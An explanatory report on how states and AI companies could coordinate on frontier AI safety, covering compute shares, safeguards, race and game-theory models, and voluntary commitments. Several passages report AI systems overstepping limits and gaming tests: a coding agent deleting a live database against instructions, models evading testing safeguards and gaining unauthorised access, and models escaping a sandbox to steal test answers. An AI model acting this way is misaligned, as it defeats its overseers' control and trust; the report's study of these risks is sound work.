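# How democratic states could coordinate on advanced AI: institutions, shared values and the spread of safeguards

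## Who would have to coordinate on advanced AI, and about what?

A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, make the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write software, answer scientific questions and work through long tasks on a computer. The companies compete with one another, and so do their governments. Coordination on advanced AI means that companies or states adjust what they do with the technology because others agree to do the same. They may share test results, adopt common rules, decide together who can buy advanced chips, or slow down. Governments have met on the subject since the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, but they have not settled who should take part. Some want the democracies to organise among themselves first and then offer terms to other countries. Others want to include rivals, above all China, from the start.

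### Frontier models and the machines behind them

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system, and a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, though definitions vary. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, treats frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (World Internet Conference, 2026), written by mostly Chinese contributors, also defines it by capability, with no fixed threshold for model size or training computation, but includes leading models in specialised fields. A model that only designs proteins could count as frontier AI under this definition but not under the narrower one. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner,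 Kerry and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under a US executive order of June 2026, officials designate "covered frontier models" through a classified process. A foreign government that wanted to match the US list might therefore be unable to see it.

Training a frontier model takes large clusters of specialised chips, and most of the known computing power in such clusters is in the United States. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) is the first report of a 40-member body that the General Assembly set up in 2025. It covers the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, of which the United States had 75% of the computing power, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%. These figures leave out undisclosed clusters and go by where a machine is located, which may differ from its owner's nationality. The panel found a smaller gap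 in models, with American institutions producing 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and everyone else 13. China thus produced about a third of the notable models with 15% of the computing power, though the comparison is rough because a notable model need not be a frontier one.

These shares limit how much any coalition could cover. A coalition of democracies that included the United States would hold between 75% and 85% of the counted computing power. Without the United States, it would hold at most 10%, the combined share of all other countries except China, democratic or not. Any coalition without China would also leave out the second-largest producer of notable models, however much computing power it held.

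Some leverage lies further up the supply chain. At several steps of chip production, a single supplier has at least 80% of the world market: the Dutch company ASML in the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC of Taiwan in leading-edge manufacturing, and the American company NVIDIA in the design of AI chips. The Netherlands is a middle power, meaning a state with significant economic or technical strength that cannot match the United States or China in AI. So are Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The United Nations panel suggests that developing AI now takes so much data, capital, computing power and energy that countries may have to pool them.

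The biggest developers' lead is also shorter than their share of the hardware suggests, because some developers release open-weight models. They publish the model's trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run and change it. According to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year. Open-weight models appeal to countries without their own developers because sensitive data can stay at home and nobody abroad can switch the model off. But the developer gives up almost all ability to prevent misuse, because users can retrain the model to remove its protections. If the gap stays that short, an agreement that binds only the makers of closed models would give less than a year of protection before anyone could download a model with comparable abilities.

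### Who can give the builders orders

Private firms produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, so company managers make the first decisions about training data, protections and release. The state where a company has its headquarters has authority over them, but the United States mostly uses that authority to make requests. The June 2026 order sets up a voluntary framework in which developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access before release, and it expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American AI institute (a government body that tests advanced models), has separate agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order gives no purpose for the 30-day window beyond identifying which models it covers, and that its connection to the institute's testing is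 unclear.

The US government can also use more forceful tools. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls, which are legal limits on supplying a technology to foreign countries or persons, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

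Chinese developers answer to the Cyberspace Administration of China and other regulators. In May 2026, the Administration and other bodies issued guidance on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision. That September, a national standards committee published the third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which has a separate part on the risks of agents.

States where a company only sells its products can set conditions on those sales. The European Union's AI Act sorts applications by risk and sets duties for each level. For example, providers of high-risk systems on the European market will have to report serious incidents, although in 2026 the Union postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months. A state with no developer, no essential supplier and a small market has little to bargain with. The United Nations counts 118 countries, mostly in the global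 South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. The United Nations panel found that even in advanced economies, most governments lack the technical staff to keep up.

### Risks that cross borders

Cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI come up repeatedly in arguments for international coordination, because no country can contain these risks through its own precautions alone.

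Cyberattacks are the best-documented threat. In 2026 The New York Times reported that US officials increasingly suspected China-linked hackers of a series of AI-assisted breaches of federal networks. The systems reportedly included the FBI's National Crime Information Center and an unclassified platform that the CIA uses, according to a summary in the Bureau of AI's *China-linked hackers suspected of ARTEX AI-assisted breaches of CIA platform* (2026). The severity of the breaches is unclear, and the Chinese Embassy rejected the allegation. There is stronger evidence that attackers are using such tools. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, reported that the US cybersecurity agency had responded to many incidents involving them, including some with Artex, the tool that officials suspect was used in the federal breaches. Artex began as a defensive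 tool, and because it is open source, no company or government can recall it. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes another case, in which the attackers' system succeeded on its own but left conspicuous traces.

There has been a warning about biological weapons, but no comparable incident. Bengio and colleagues record that several companies released models in 2025 with extra protections because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop such a weapon. A pathogen released in one country can spread to others, whatever their rules on AI.

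Loss of control means that one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. No publicly known case meets that definition, but smaller failures have occurred. In July 2025 an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database although the user had asked it to pause changes. By September 2026 leaders of 20 countries and the President of the European Commission were describing more serious incidents. Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published, refers to AI systems that had circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. The World Internet Conference contributors consider the conditions that could trigger a catastrophic loss of control insufficiently understood. States therefore have to decide how much to give up to reduce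 a risk whose likelihood nobody can state with confidence.

### The main kinds of safeguard

A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure that lowers the chance that a model causes serious harm. Developers can apply some safeguards while building the model. They can leave dangerous material, such as certain virology papers, out of the training data. They can also train the model to refuse harmful requests, and collect the tricks people use to get round refusals so that they can train it to resist those too. In pre-deployment testing, evaluators then check the model for dangerous abilities, and "red teams" of specialists try to break its defences.

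Once the model is in use, filters screen its inputs and outputs, and staff look for accounts that show signs of misuse. A sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, keeps an agent away from systems it should not touch. In sensitive work, a person may have to approve each important action. The weights also need security, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's filters. Other measures include a procedure for shutting the model down and a channel for reporting incidents.

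All of these safeguards can fail. Filters work well against accidents but less well against determined attackers, and human supervisors tend to trust the machine more than they should. Models have become better at telling a test from real use, so testing before release can miss a dangerous ability. The 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* cites tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Developers therefore combine several measures and hope that one catches what another misses.

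A company can install a filter on its own, but comparing its test results with a competitor's requires a common method and some trust. A company also gains little by promising to hold back a model if a rival releases an equivalent the next month.

### Information, standards, access and pace

Proposals for coordination concern four different objects, and each needs different partners.

Information, such as test results, incident reports and early warnings, is the easiest thing to share. Two parties are enough for an exchange, and neither has to slow down for it. On 9 November 2026 nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), whose text the Government of the Netherlands published. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, but only recognised "the value" of aligning how they classify incidents.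 When World Internet Conference contributors examined 24 countries, they found relatively stable arrangements for sharing incidents and near misses in fewer than 30% of them. Governments also depend on developers for test data, since they mostly receive what companies choose to share.

Standards specify how to test a model, what result counts as dangerous and what the developer must then do. At present, developers define their own risk thresholds, without standard evaluations or outside verification. There is interest in common tests on both sides of the political divide. The Paris signatories committed to a common framework for evaluation, and in July the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology had called on organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation capabilities and benchmarks. If the two efforts produce incompatible tests, other countries will have trouble comparing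 American models with Chinese ones.

Access to technology covers chips, cloud computing, models and their weights. The countries that control the supply can share or withhold it, so access is their natural source of leverage. Access is also what many other governments want most. In the consultations before the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A government short of computing power will probably judge a safety agreement in part by whether it provides computing power.

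The pace of development is the hardest of the four to coordinate on. It covers how quickly companies train and release stronger models, and whether they stop when a test goes badly. Whoever slows down alone may lose to a rival who does not. In Paris the developers committed to mechanisms that can pause or shut down models within their control, including during training, but they have not agreed on when to use them. The leaders behind the September call went somewhat further and asked United Nations members to explore an institution that could convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Given where the computing power is, an agreement on pace without the United States would miss most of the activity it was meant to slow, and one without China would leave the Americans' main competitor free to continue. Incident reporting does not require both countries to take part and can begin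 with whoever is willing.

### Which states count as democratic

There is no agreed list of democracies. Three organisations publish the ratings that scholars and officials use most. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, counts a country as an electoral democracy if it holds free and fair multiparty elections and protects speech and association well enough to make those elections meaningful. V-Dem counts it as a liberal democracy if it also has the rule of law, with courts and a legislature that restrain the executive. Freedom House, an American organisation, awards up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties, and sorts countries into Free, Partly Free and Not Free. The Economist Intelligence Unit in London combines 60 indicators into a score out of ten. It calls countries that score above eight "full democracies" and those that score above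 six and up to eight "flawed democracies".

Democracy indexes draw the line between democracies and other states in different places. In editions published in 2025, the Economist Intelligence Unit rated Singapore a flawed democracy, Freedom House rated it Partly Free and V-Dem classified it as an electoral autocracy. Ratings also change from year to year, for both large and small states.

Groups of states that work together on AI seldom follow any of these lines. Leaders from Canada, Germany and every Nordic country except Sweden signed the September call. So did leaders from Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, all four of which Freedom House rated Not Free in 2025. Bahrain also signed the Paris Declaration, alongside Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Kazakhstan has also joined Pax Silica, the American-led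 group on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, which had 24 signatories after its June summit. Supply chains, money and willingness to sign seem to have mattered more than elections. The United States, home to three quarters of the counted computing power, signed neither the September call nor the Paris Declaration.

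## Why do competitors cut safety, and what can coordination change?

A developer that holds a model back for more testing bears all the losses from the delay, while much of the benefit goes to others and a rival that doesn't wait can wipe out the rest. Every competitor can therefore end up doing less on safety than it would like, even if none of them is reckless. Economists call this a collective action problem, and a few small mathematical models describe how it might arise in AI. The models help identify which features of a race make it dangerous, and so what an agreement would need to change, but they cannot predict what a given company will do.

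Drug companies also profit from reaching the market first, yet they do not generally race to skimp on safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, attribute this to regulation, liability law and market forces, which make a safety failure expensive for the company responsible. They expect all three to work less well for AI. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and regulators have trouble doing so. Many of the people harmed by a failure will not have bought the product. A company also cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to guard against a catastrophe.

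### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. For example, a team with capability 0.8 that chooses safety 0.4 scores 0.4. It beats a team with capability 0.5 that chooses safety 0.25, but its system has a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

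How far the teams cut safety depends on how much they mind losing. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much worse it considers a rival's safe success than its own. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. The model does not cover values above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe success.

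Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows only its own capability, and that any capability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. In equilibrium, where neither team can do better by changing its own choice, each sets its safety at the same fraction k of its capability. To find k, consider a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/(1 − k), and winning instead of losing is worth e × s, or e × k × c. The price is an extra risk of ε in all the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability c. Gain and price balance when k = 1/(1 + e). With n teams there are more rivals to overtake, and the result becomes:

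s = c/(ne − e + 1)

With two teams and enmity (e) at 1, each team's safety is half its capability. The more capable team wins. Its capability averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3 and the chance of disaster is 2/3. If enmity falls to 0.2, the chance of disaster falls to about 0.44. With five teams and enmity at 1, the winner is more capable on average (5/6), but its safety is only a fifth of its capability, so the chance of disaster rises to 5/6. These figures assume that dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest capability to the highest, which may be far from true of real AI development, so they are not forecasts.

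Under the same assumptions, if a binding agreement made both teams choose full safety, the more capable one would still win, but without any risk of disaster. At e = 1, each team's expected payoff, before it learns its capability, would rise from 1/6 to 1/2. The agreement would need enforcement, however, because at e = 1 a team of any capability could gain by slightly reducing its own safety if it trusted its rival to comply. At e = 0.2, only teams with a capability below 0.2 would gain by cheating. Lower enmity therefore helps even where there is an agreement, because fewer parties have a reason to break it.

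### When it helps to know where rivals stand

One might expect races to become safer when competitors know more about each other. Armstrong and colleagues found that the opposite can happen. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity and range of capability | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, capability from 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
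| e = 1, capability from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.2, capability from 0 to 1 | 0% | 44% | 19% |

When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the big risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When everything is public, the leader cuts safety whenever the other team is close behind, even if both are strong. But in the bottom row, where enmity is low, public information is safer than private information, because the leader needs only a modest lead before it can adopt full safety. So the claim in the paper's abstract that danger increases the more teams know is too sweeping. Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row, but it requires teams not to know their own strength, which was more plausible in 2013 than it is now that developers publish benchmark scores.

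The result also depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace it with a contest partly decided by luck. A parameter m, which they call decisiveness, sets how much a lead improves the chance of winning. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows the leader's chance of winning approaches 100%. At m = 6, a competitor with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and one with a lead of 0.5 wins about 95% of the time. In their main example, where enmity is 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. Below that, competitors who can see each other's position gain too little from cutting safety for public information to be more dangerous. More decisive races are also generally more dangerous, whatever the competitors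 know.

Some historical evidence supports this. Fear of a German atomic bomb helped push the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build one, ahead despite its physicists' safety worries. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail. In 1957 the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States began a rapid build-up. By 1961 the United States had learned that it had 40 such missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Emery-Xu and colleagues count this as a case of private information making a race worse. However, the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, after it knew it was ahead, even though a wide and public gap should have calmed the race in their model.

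### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Game theory has two standard models of why cooperation fails, each with a different remedy. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Trust doesn't help, because a side that is certain the other will cooperate still does best by defecting. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will too, and a hare if not, so mutual trust is enough for them to cooperate.

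Askell and colleagues apply this to AI companies. To cooperate, in their sense, is to keep up an acceptable level of spending on responsible development, and companies that do so can go on competing in everything else. A company should cooperate if that has the higher expected payoff, given how likely it thinks the other company is to do the same. Five things make this more likely:

- confidence that the other company will cooperate
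- a large gain when both cooperate
- a small loss for a company that cooperates alone
- a small gain for a company that exploits the other's cooperation
- a large loss when both defect

A stag hunt is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma because any change that solves the dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but not the reverse. Repeated dealings also help, since a company that cheats can expect the others to retaliate later. But if one company might suddenly pull far ahead, the others may never get the chance to retaliate.

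The main question in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) is which picture fits AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that is at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of cognitive work. The paper starts from the view of those who favour racing, then revises the payoffs in three steps. The last column of the table applies the expected-payoff test of Askell and colleagues to each set of numbers.

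| Stage of the argument | Neither races | One side races alone | Both race | One side alone refrains | Confidence in the rival's restraint at which refraining pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | None is enough |
| Racing is more dangerous than its supporters think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | None is enough |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | None is enough |
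| Cooperation is possible and valuable | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | More than one third |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the numbers to count, so the one third is an illustration. The order is enough to show that their case is weakest at its last step. The first step lowers the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1, which makes the outcome worse but leaves a prisoner's dilemma. The second rests on doubts about whether the first state with AGI could dominate the others. A small lead might not suffice, rivals could steal the model, and a state that feared defeat might sabotage the leader's data centres. Even then, racing does at least as well as refraining whatever the other side does. Only the last step turns the game into a stag hunt, and it depends on states being able to find and keep agreements that make mutual restraint more valuable. Someone who doubts that they can may accept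 the rest of the argument and still want to race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival were certain to race regardless. They consider that case unrealistic because a state's own behaviour affects its rival's. If one side races because it expects the other to, it gives the other a reason to do so. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes a similar pattern in law-making, where officials and companies cite foreign competition as a reason to remove safety rules, and each country that races adds to the danger for all. Such fears can exceed the evidence. As recently as October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, wrote that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. In a stag hunt, though, a false belief that the other side is racing does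 as much damage as a true one, because either gives a state reason to race.

### When a better safeguard does not lower the risk

A new safeguard can lead a developer to release a more powerful model, which may cancel the safety gain. Suppose a developer has two versions of a model, a modest one with a 4% chance of causing a disaster and a powerful one with an 8% chance. The developer finds 8% too high and releases the modest version. A new safeguard then halves both risks, to 2% and 4%. The powerful version is now as safe as the modest one was, so the developer releases it instead, and the risk stays at 4% even though the safeguard worked as intended. If the safeguard had cut the powerful version's risk only to 6%, and competition had led the developer to accept that, the risk would have risen.

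Risk compensation occurs when people use the margin a safeguard gives them to go faster or take more risk, which cancels some or all of the safety gain. It differs from moral hazard, in which people take more risk because someone else will bear the harm.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, show how competition can cause a safety improvement to raise the chance of disaster. In their model, two states race to deploy a risky technology that they understand better as time passes. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a cautious version or deploy the most powerful version it can build. In one example, enmity is 0.3, on the same scale that Armstrong and colleagues use, and one state starts ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries a risk of disaster above about 20%, both states wait at first, then deploy the cautious version if the laggard catches up.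 Between about 17% and 20%, the leader deploys the cautious version while the laggard waits, and both deploy the most powerful version if the laggard catches up. Below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they have from the start. A research advance that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore move the states from their most careful behaviour to their least careful, and the overall chance of disaster would rise. Further improvements would reduce that chance, because the states would already be taking the greatest risk available to them.

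In this model, lower enmity between competitors never raises the overall risk and often reduces it. But it also makes a modest safety improvement more likely to backfire, because friendlier competitors show more restraint to begin with and may abandon it once the technology is safer. Bitter rivals may already be using the most dangerous version they have, in which case making it safer helps. This is a limited argument for sharing safeguards with rivals as well as friends. Stafford and colleagues advise researchers in some situations to hold back small advances until they add up to a substantial one, or to work on making a less powerful version safer so that states will choose it. These findings come from a working draft that assumes competitors settle on the least dangerous equilibrium open to them. The draft shows that risk compensation can occur, but it doesn't measure how often it does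 among AI developers.

### What an agreement could change

The models suggest five levers: fewer racers, lower enmity, verified information, cheaper safety and a shared prize.

Merging teams reduces the number of racers. In the example with enmity at 1, going from five teams to two lowers the chance of disaster from 83% to 67%. More teams can be safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because a weak and careless team is then less likely to win. At an enmity of 0.5, though, five teams become safer than two only once the risk is down to about 5%. For states, the usual proposal for merging is a joint development project.

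Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims. Whether shared values lower enmity is an empirical question. Sharing the prize also lowers enmity, e in the model, because a rival's victory harms the loser less if the loser is sure of a large share of the benefits. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, studies a bargain of this kind, in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of being first are high, it works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on a comparable exchange, in which states forgo nuclear weapons and receive peaceful nuclear technology.

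Neither friendship nor sharing is enough by itself. In the two-team example where each side knows only its own capability, the risk stays above one third however small enmity (e) becomes. A team that raises its safety alone mostly makes a less careful team more likely to win. Reducing how much precautions slow teams down can do more, for instance with tests that take days instead of months. If full precautions slowed a team half as much, the risk at e = 1 would fall from 67% to 33%, and at e = 0.2 it would be 12%. Making the most powerful version somewhat less dangerous is a different measure, and it can lead teams to compensate by taking more risks.

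Information needs the most careful handling. Evidence that a rival keeps its safety promises builds the confidence that cooperation in a stag hunt requires, but evidence of how near it is to winning can start a sprint if the race is close and decisive. The ideal inspection would confirm that a developer had run its tests and respected agreed limits while revealing little about what its next model can do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that many verification methods could expose sensitive information, and they call for research on how to limit this. They also distinguish verification, which shows whether a party has cheated, from enforcement, which penalizes cheating, for example through economic sanctions. In a true prisoner's dilemma, verification alone is not enough, because the parties will cooperate only if the payoffs change.

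The size of the gap between leader and laggard could be a sixth lever, but models differ on whether narrowing or widening it improves safety. Armstrong and colleagues find that when capabilities are public, a close rival makes the leader careless. Stafford and colleagues find that a laggard can be more dangerous when it is behind than when it has caught up, if enmity is high and its inferior technology still has a decent chance of winning. A laggard that is hopelessly far behind tends to give up. In principle, then, a middle power could make the world safer either by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader get further ahead. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating this as general advice and suggest that reducing enmity, or persuading both sides not to deploy, may work better.

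### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume that the race ends and that whoever finishes first takes the prize. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may instead be an endless race to stay ahead. A developer can also benefit from coming second, by learning from the leader's mistakes and copying its research. If being first is worth little, the pressure to cut safety is weaker than any of the figures above suggest.

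Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption and find that the risk grows as the loser's conduct matters more. Each side then bears part of the danger the other creates and gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so both spend less on safety. This version seems closer to the present, when several companies run powerful models at once and open-weight models follow close behind.

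The models also assume that all teams agree on how dangerous the technology is and that each knows exactly what risk it takes when it chooses s. Real developers hold very different views, and one that sees little danger may cut safety without believing that it has broken any promise. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis treats cooperation as a yes-or-no choice that the other side can observe, whereas real agreements can be vague enough for honest parties to dispute whether anyone has broken them. There is also no accepted way to measure enmity between, say, two AI companies, and Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that decisiveness is hard to quantify.

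Finally, each competitor in these models is a single decision-maker, which a country is not. The private companies that build most of the leading AI models compete with firms at home as well as abroad. A government that promises another government restraint still has to get its own companies to comply, and those companies may see a domestic firm as their most dangerous rival.

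## What can competing AI companies agree on by themselves?

Since 2023, companies that build frontier models have made several joint promises about safety. In most, each company agrees to manage the risks of its own models by its own standards. Some companies have also agreed to warn one another of dangers. None of these agreements limits how fast anyone may train or release stronger models, even though the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all said in 2026 that development should slow down.

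### The Seoul commitments

Seven American companies made the first well-known set of pledges in July 2023, which the Biden administration published as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The pledges included testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the more demanding Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four others joined later. The signatories came from North America, Europe, the Middle East, South Korea and China.

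Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. It also agreed to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training
- set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it
- explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds, and what it will do if a model reaches one
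- assign staff and resources to this work
- report publicly on how it carries out the commitments, with exceptions for dangerous details and some commercial secrets

Under the strictest clause, a company must not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard can bring the model's risks below the threshold. As written, this commits the company to stop even if its competitors continue. But each company chooses its own thresholds, with advice from its home government and others "as appropriate", and decides for itself whether a model has reached them. A company that sets a very high threshold, or raises an old one, can keep building without breaking the commitment.

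### How well companies have kept their promises

By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the 20 signatories had published a safety framework, according to a count by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. The count includes both thin and detailed frameworks. Elon Musk's company xAI released only a draft in time for the Paris summit and said a revised version would follow within three months. It published the final framework in August 2025, about three months late.

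In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public several weeks before publishing the model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise. Google replied that it was fulfilling the commitments and that outside testers, including the British AI institute, had examined the model. The Seoul commitments include public transparency but set no deadline for reporting on an individual model, so their wording doesn't settle whether Google broke them.

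A panel of independent experts graded eight developers for the December 2025 *AI Safety Index* of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D on its plans for keeping control of AI that surpasses human abilities. Two of the eight, DeepSeek and Alibaba, had never signed the Seoul commitments.

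*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the earlier American pledges. The average was just over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores depend on what companies disclose, so a company with excellent security would score badly if it didn't report it. The low scores on model weights are therefore better evidence that companies report too little about their security than that their security is poor.

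Some companies have also weakened their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework allowing it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and make sure it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It argued that if only careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

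Both changes make a company's caution depend on what its rivals do. This can be reasonable in a stag hunt, where restraint benefits a company only if the others show it too. But one careless competitor can then lead several companies to loosen their rules, which the Seoul clause on stopping should have prevented.

An incident in July 2026 showed how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a company has reached one of its own limits. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company has promised to pause development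 until it has better controls. By the end of July, OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had reached the threshold, but said it had deactivated and encrypted the more capable model, an unreleased research prototype, and restricted researchers' access to it.

### Warning one another

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six had signed an agreement on sharing information about weaknesses in models and their safeguards, attempts to attack or misuse models, and new abilities that could threaten public safety. A company that finds a way past its own filters can then warn the others before attackers try the same method on them.

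This kind of cooperation requires little of its members, since passing on a warning doesn't slow anyone down. They also have a reason to take part, because a disaster caused by one company's model could bring lawsuits and regulation on all of them. However, the exchange is confidential, so outsiders cannot check how often companies use it or whether they withhold the most embarrassing findings. A company that receives a warning also doesn't have to delay a release because of it.

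OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic began working together more closely in the summer of 2026. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told a briefing in Washington that the partnerships had been active for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). He compared them to aviation, where competing firms have worked together on safety for decades. Kitson mentions no written terms, so it is unclear what the companies owe one another or what would count as a breach.

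The comparison with aviation is only partly reassuring, because airlines and aircraft makers share safety data but also need government certificates before they can fly. A manufacturer that ignored a known defect could lose its permission to operate, while an AI developer that ignores another laboratory's warning faces no such penalty under these partnerships.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

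On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump has ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the accord's wording on hacking to recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond test environments.

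The companies promised four layers of controls and audits. On 3 December they met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists in full:

| Layer | What each company promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking other systems | Plan and timeline by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
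| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended | Hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the audit |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and see that the company fixes any problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

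Common dates make it easier for companies to act without fear of going first, because all six take on the burden at about the same time. But the promise about the board is not firm. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January.

The accord goes further than the Seoul commitments on outside checks, because every signatory now promises to have outside auditors and board oversight. It is weaker on stopping unsafe models, because its four layers include no risk threshold and no duty to give up a model that the company cannot make safe. Auditors assess whether a company's controls work as intended, so a company whose controls were intended to do little could pass. The accord's effect therefore depends largely on the minimum standards due in January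 and on the regular meetings at which the companies have agreed to work out common standards and best practices. They can draw on a framework for AI safety audits published by a start-up called AIUC. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) also notes that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices before they signed.

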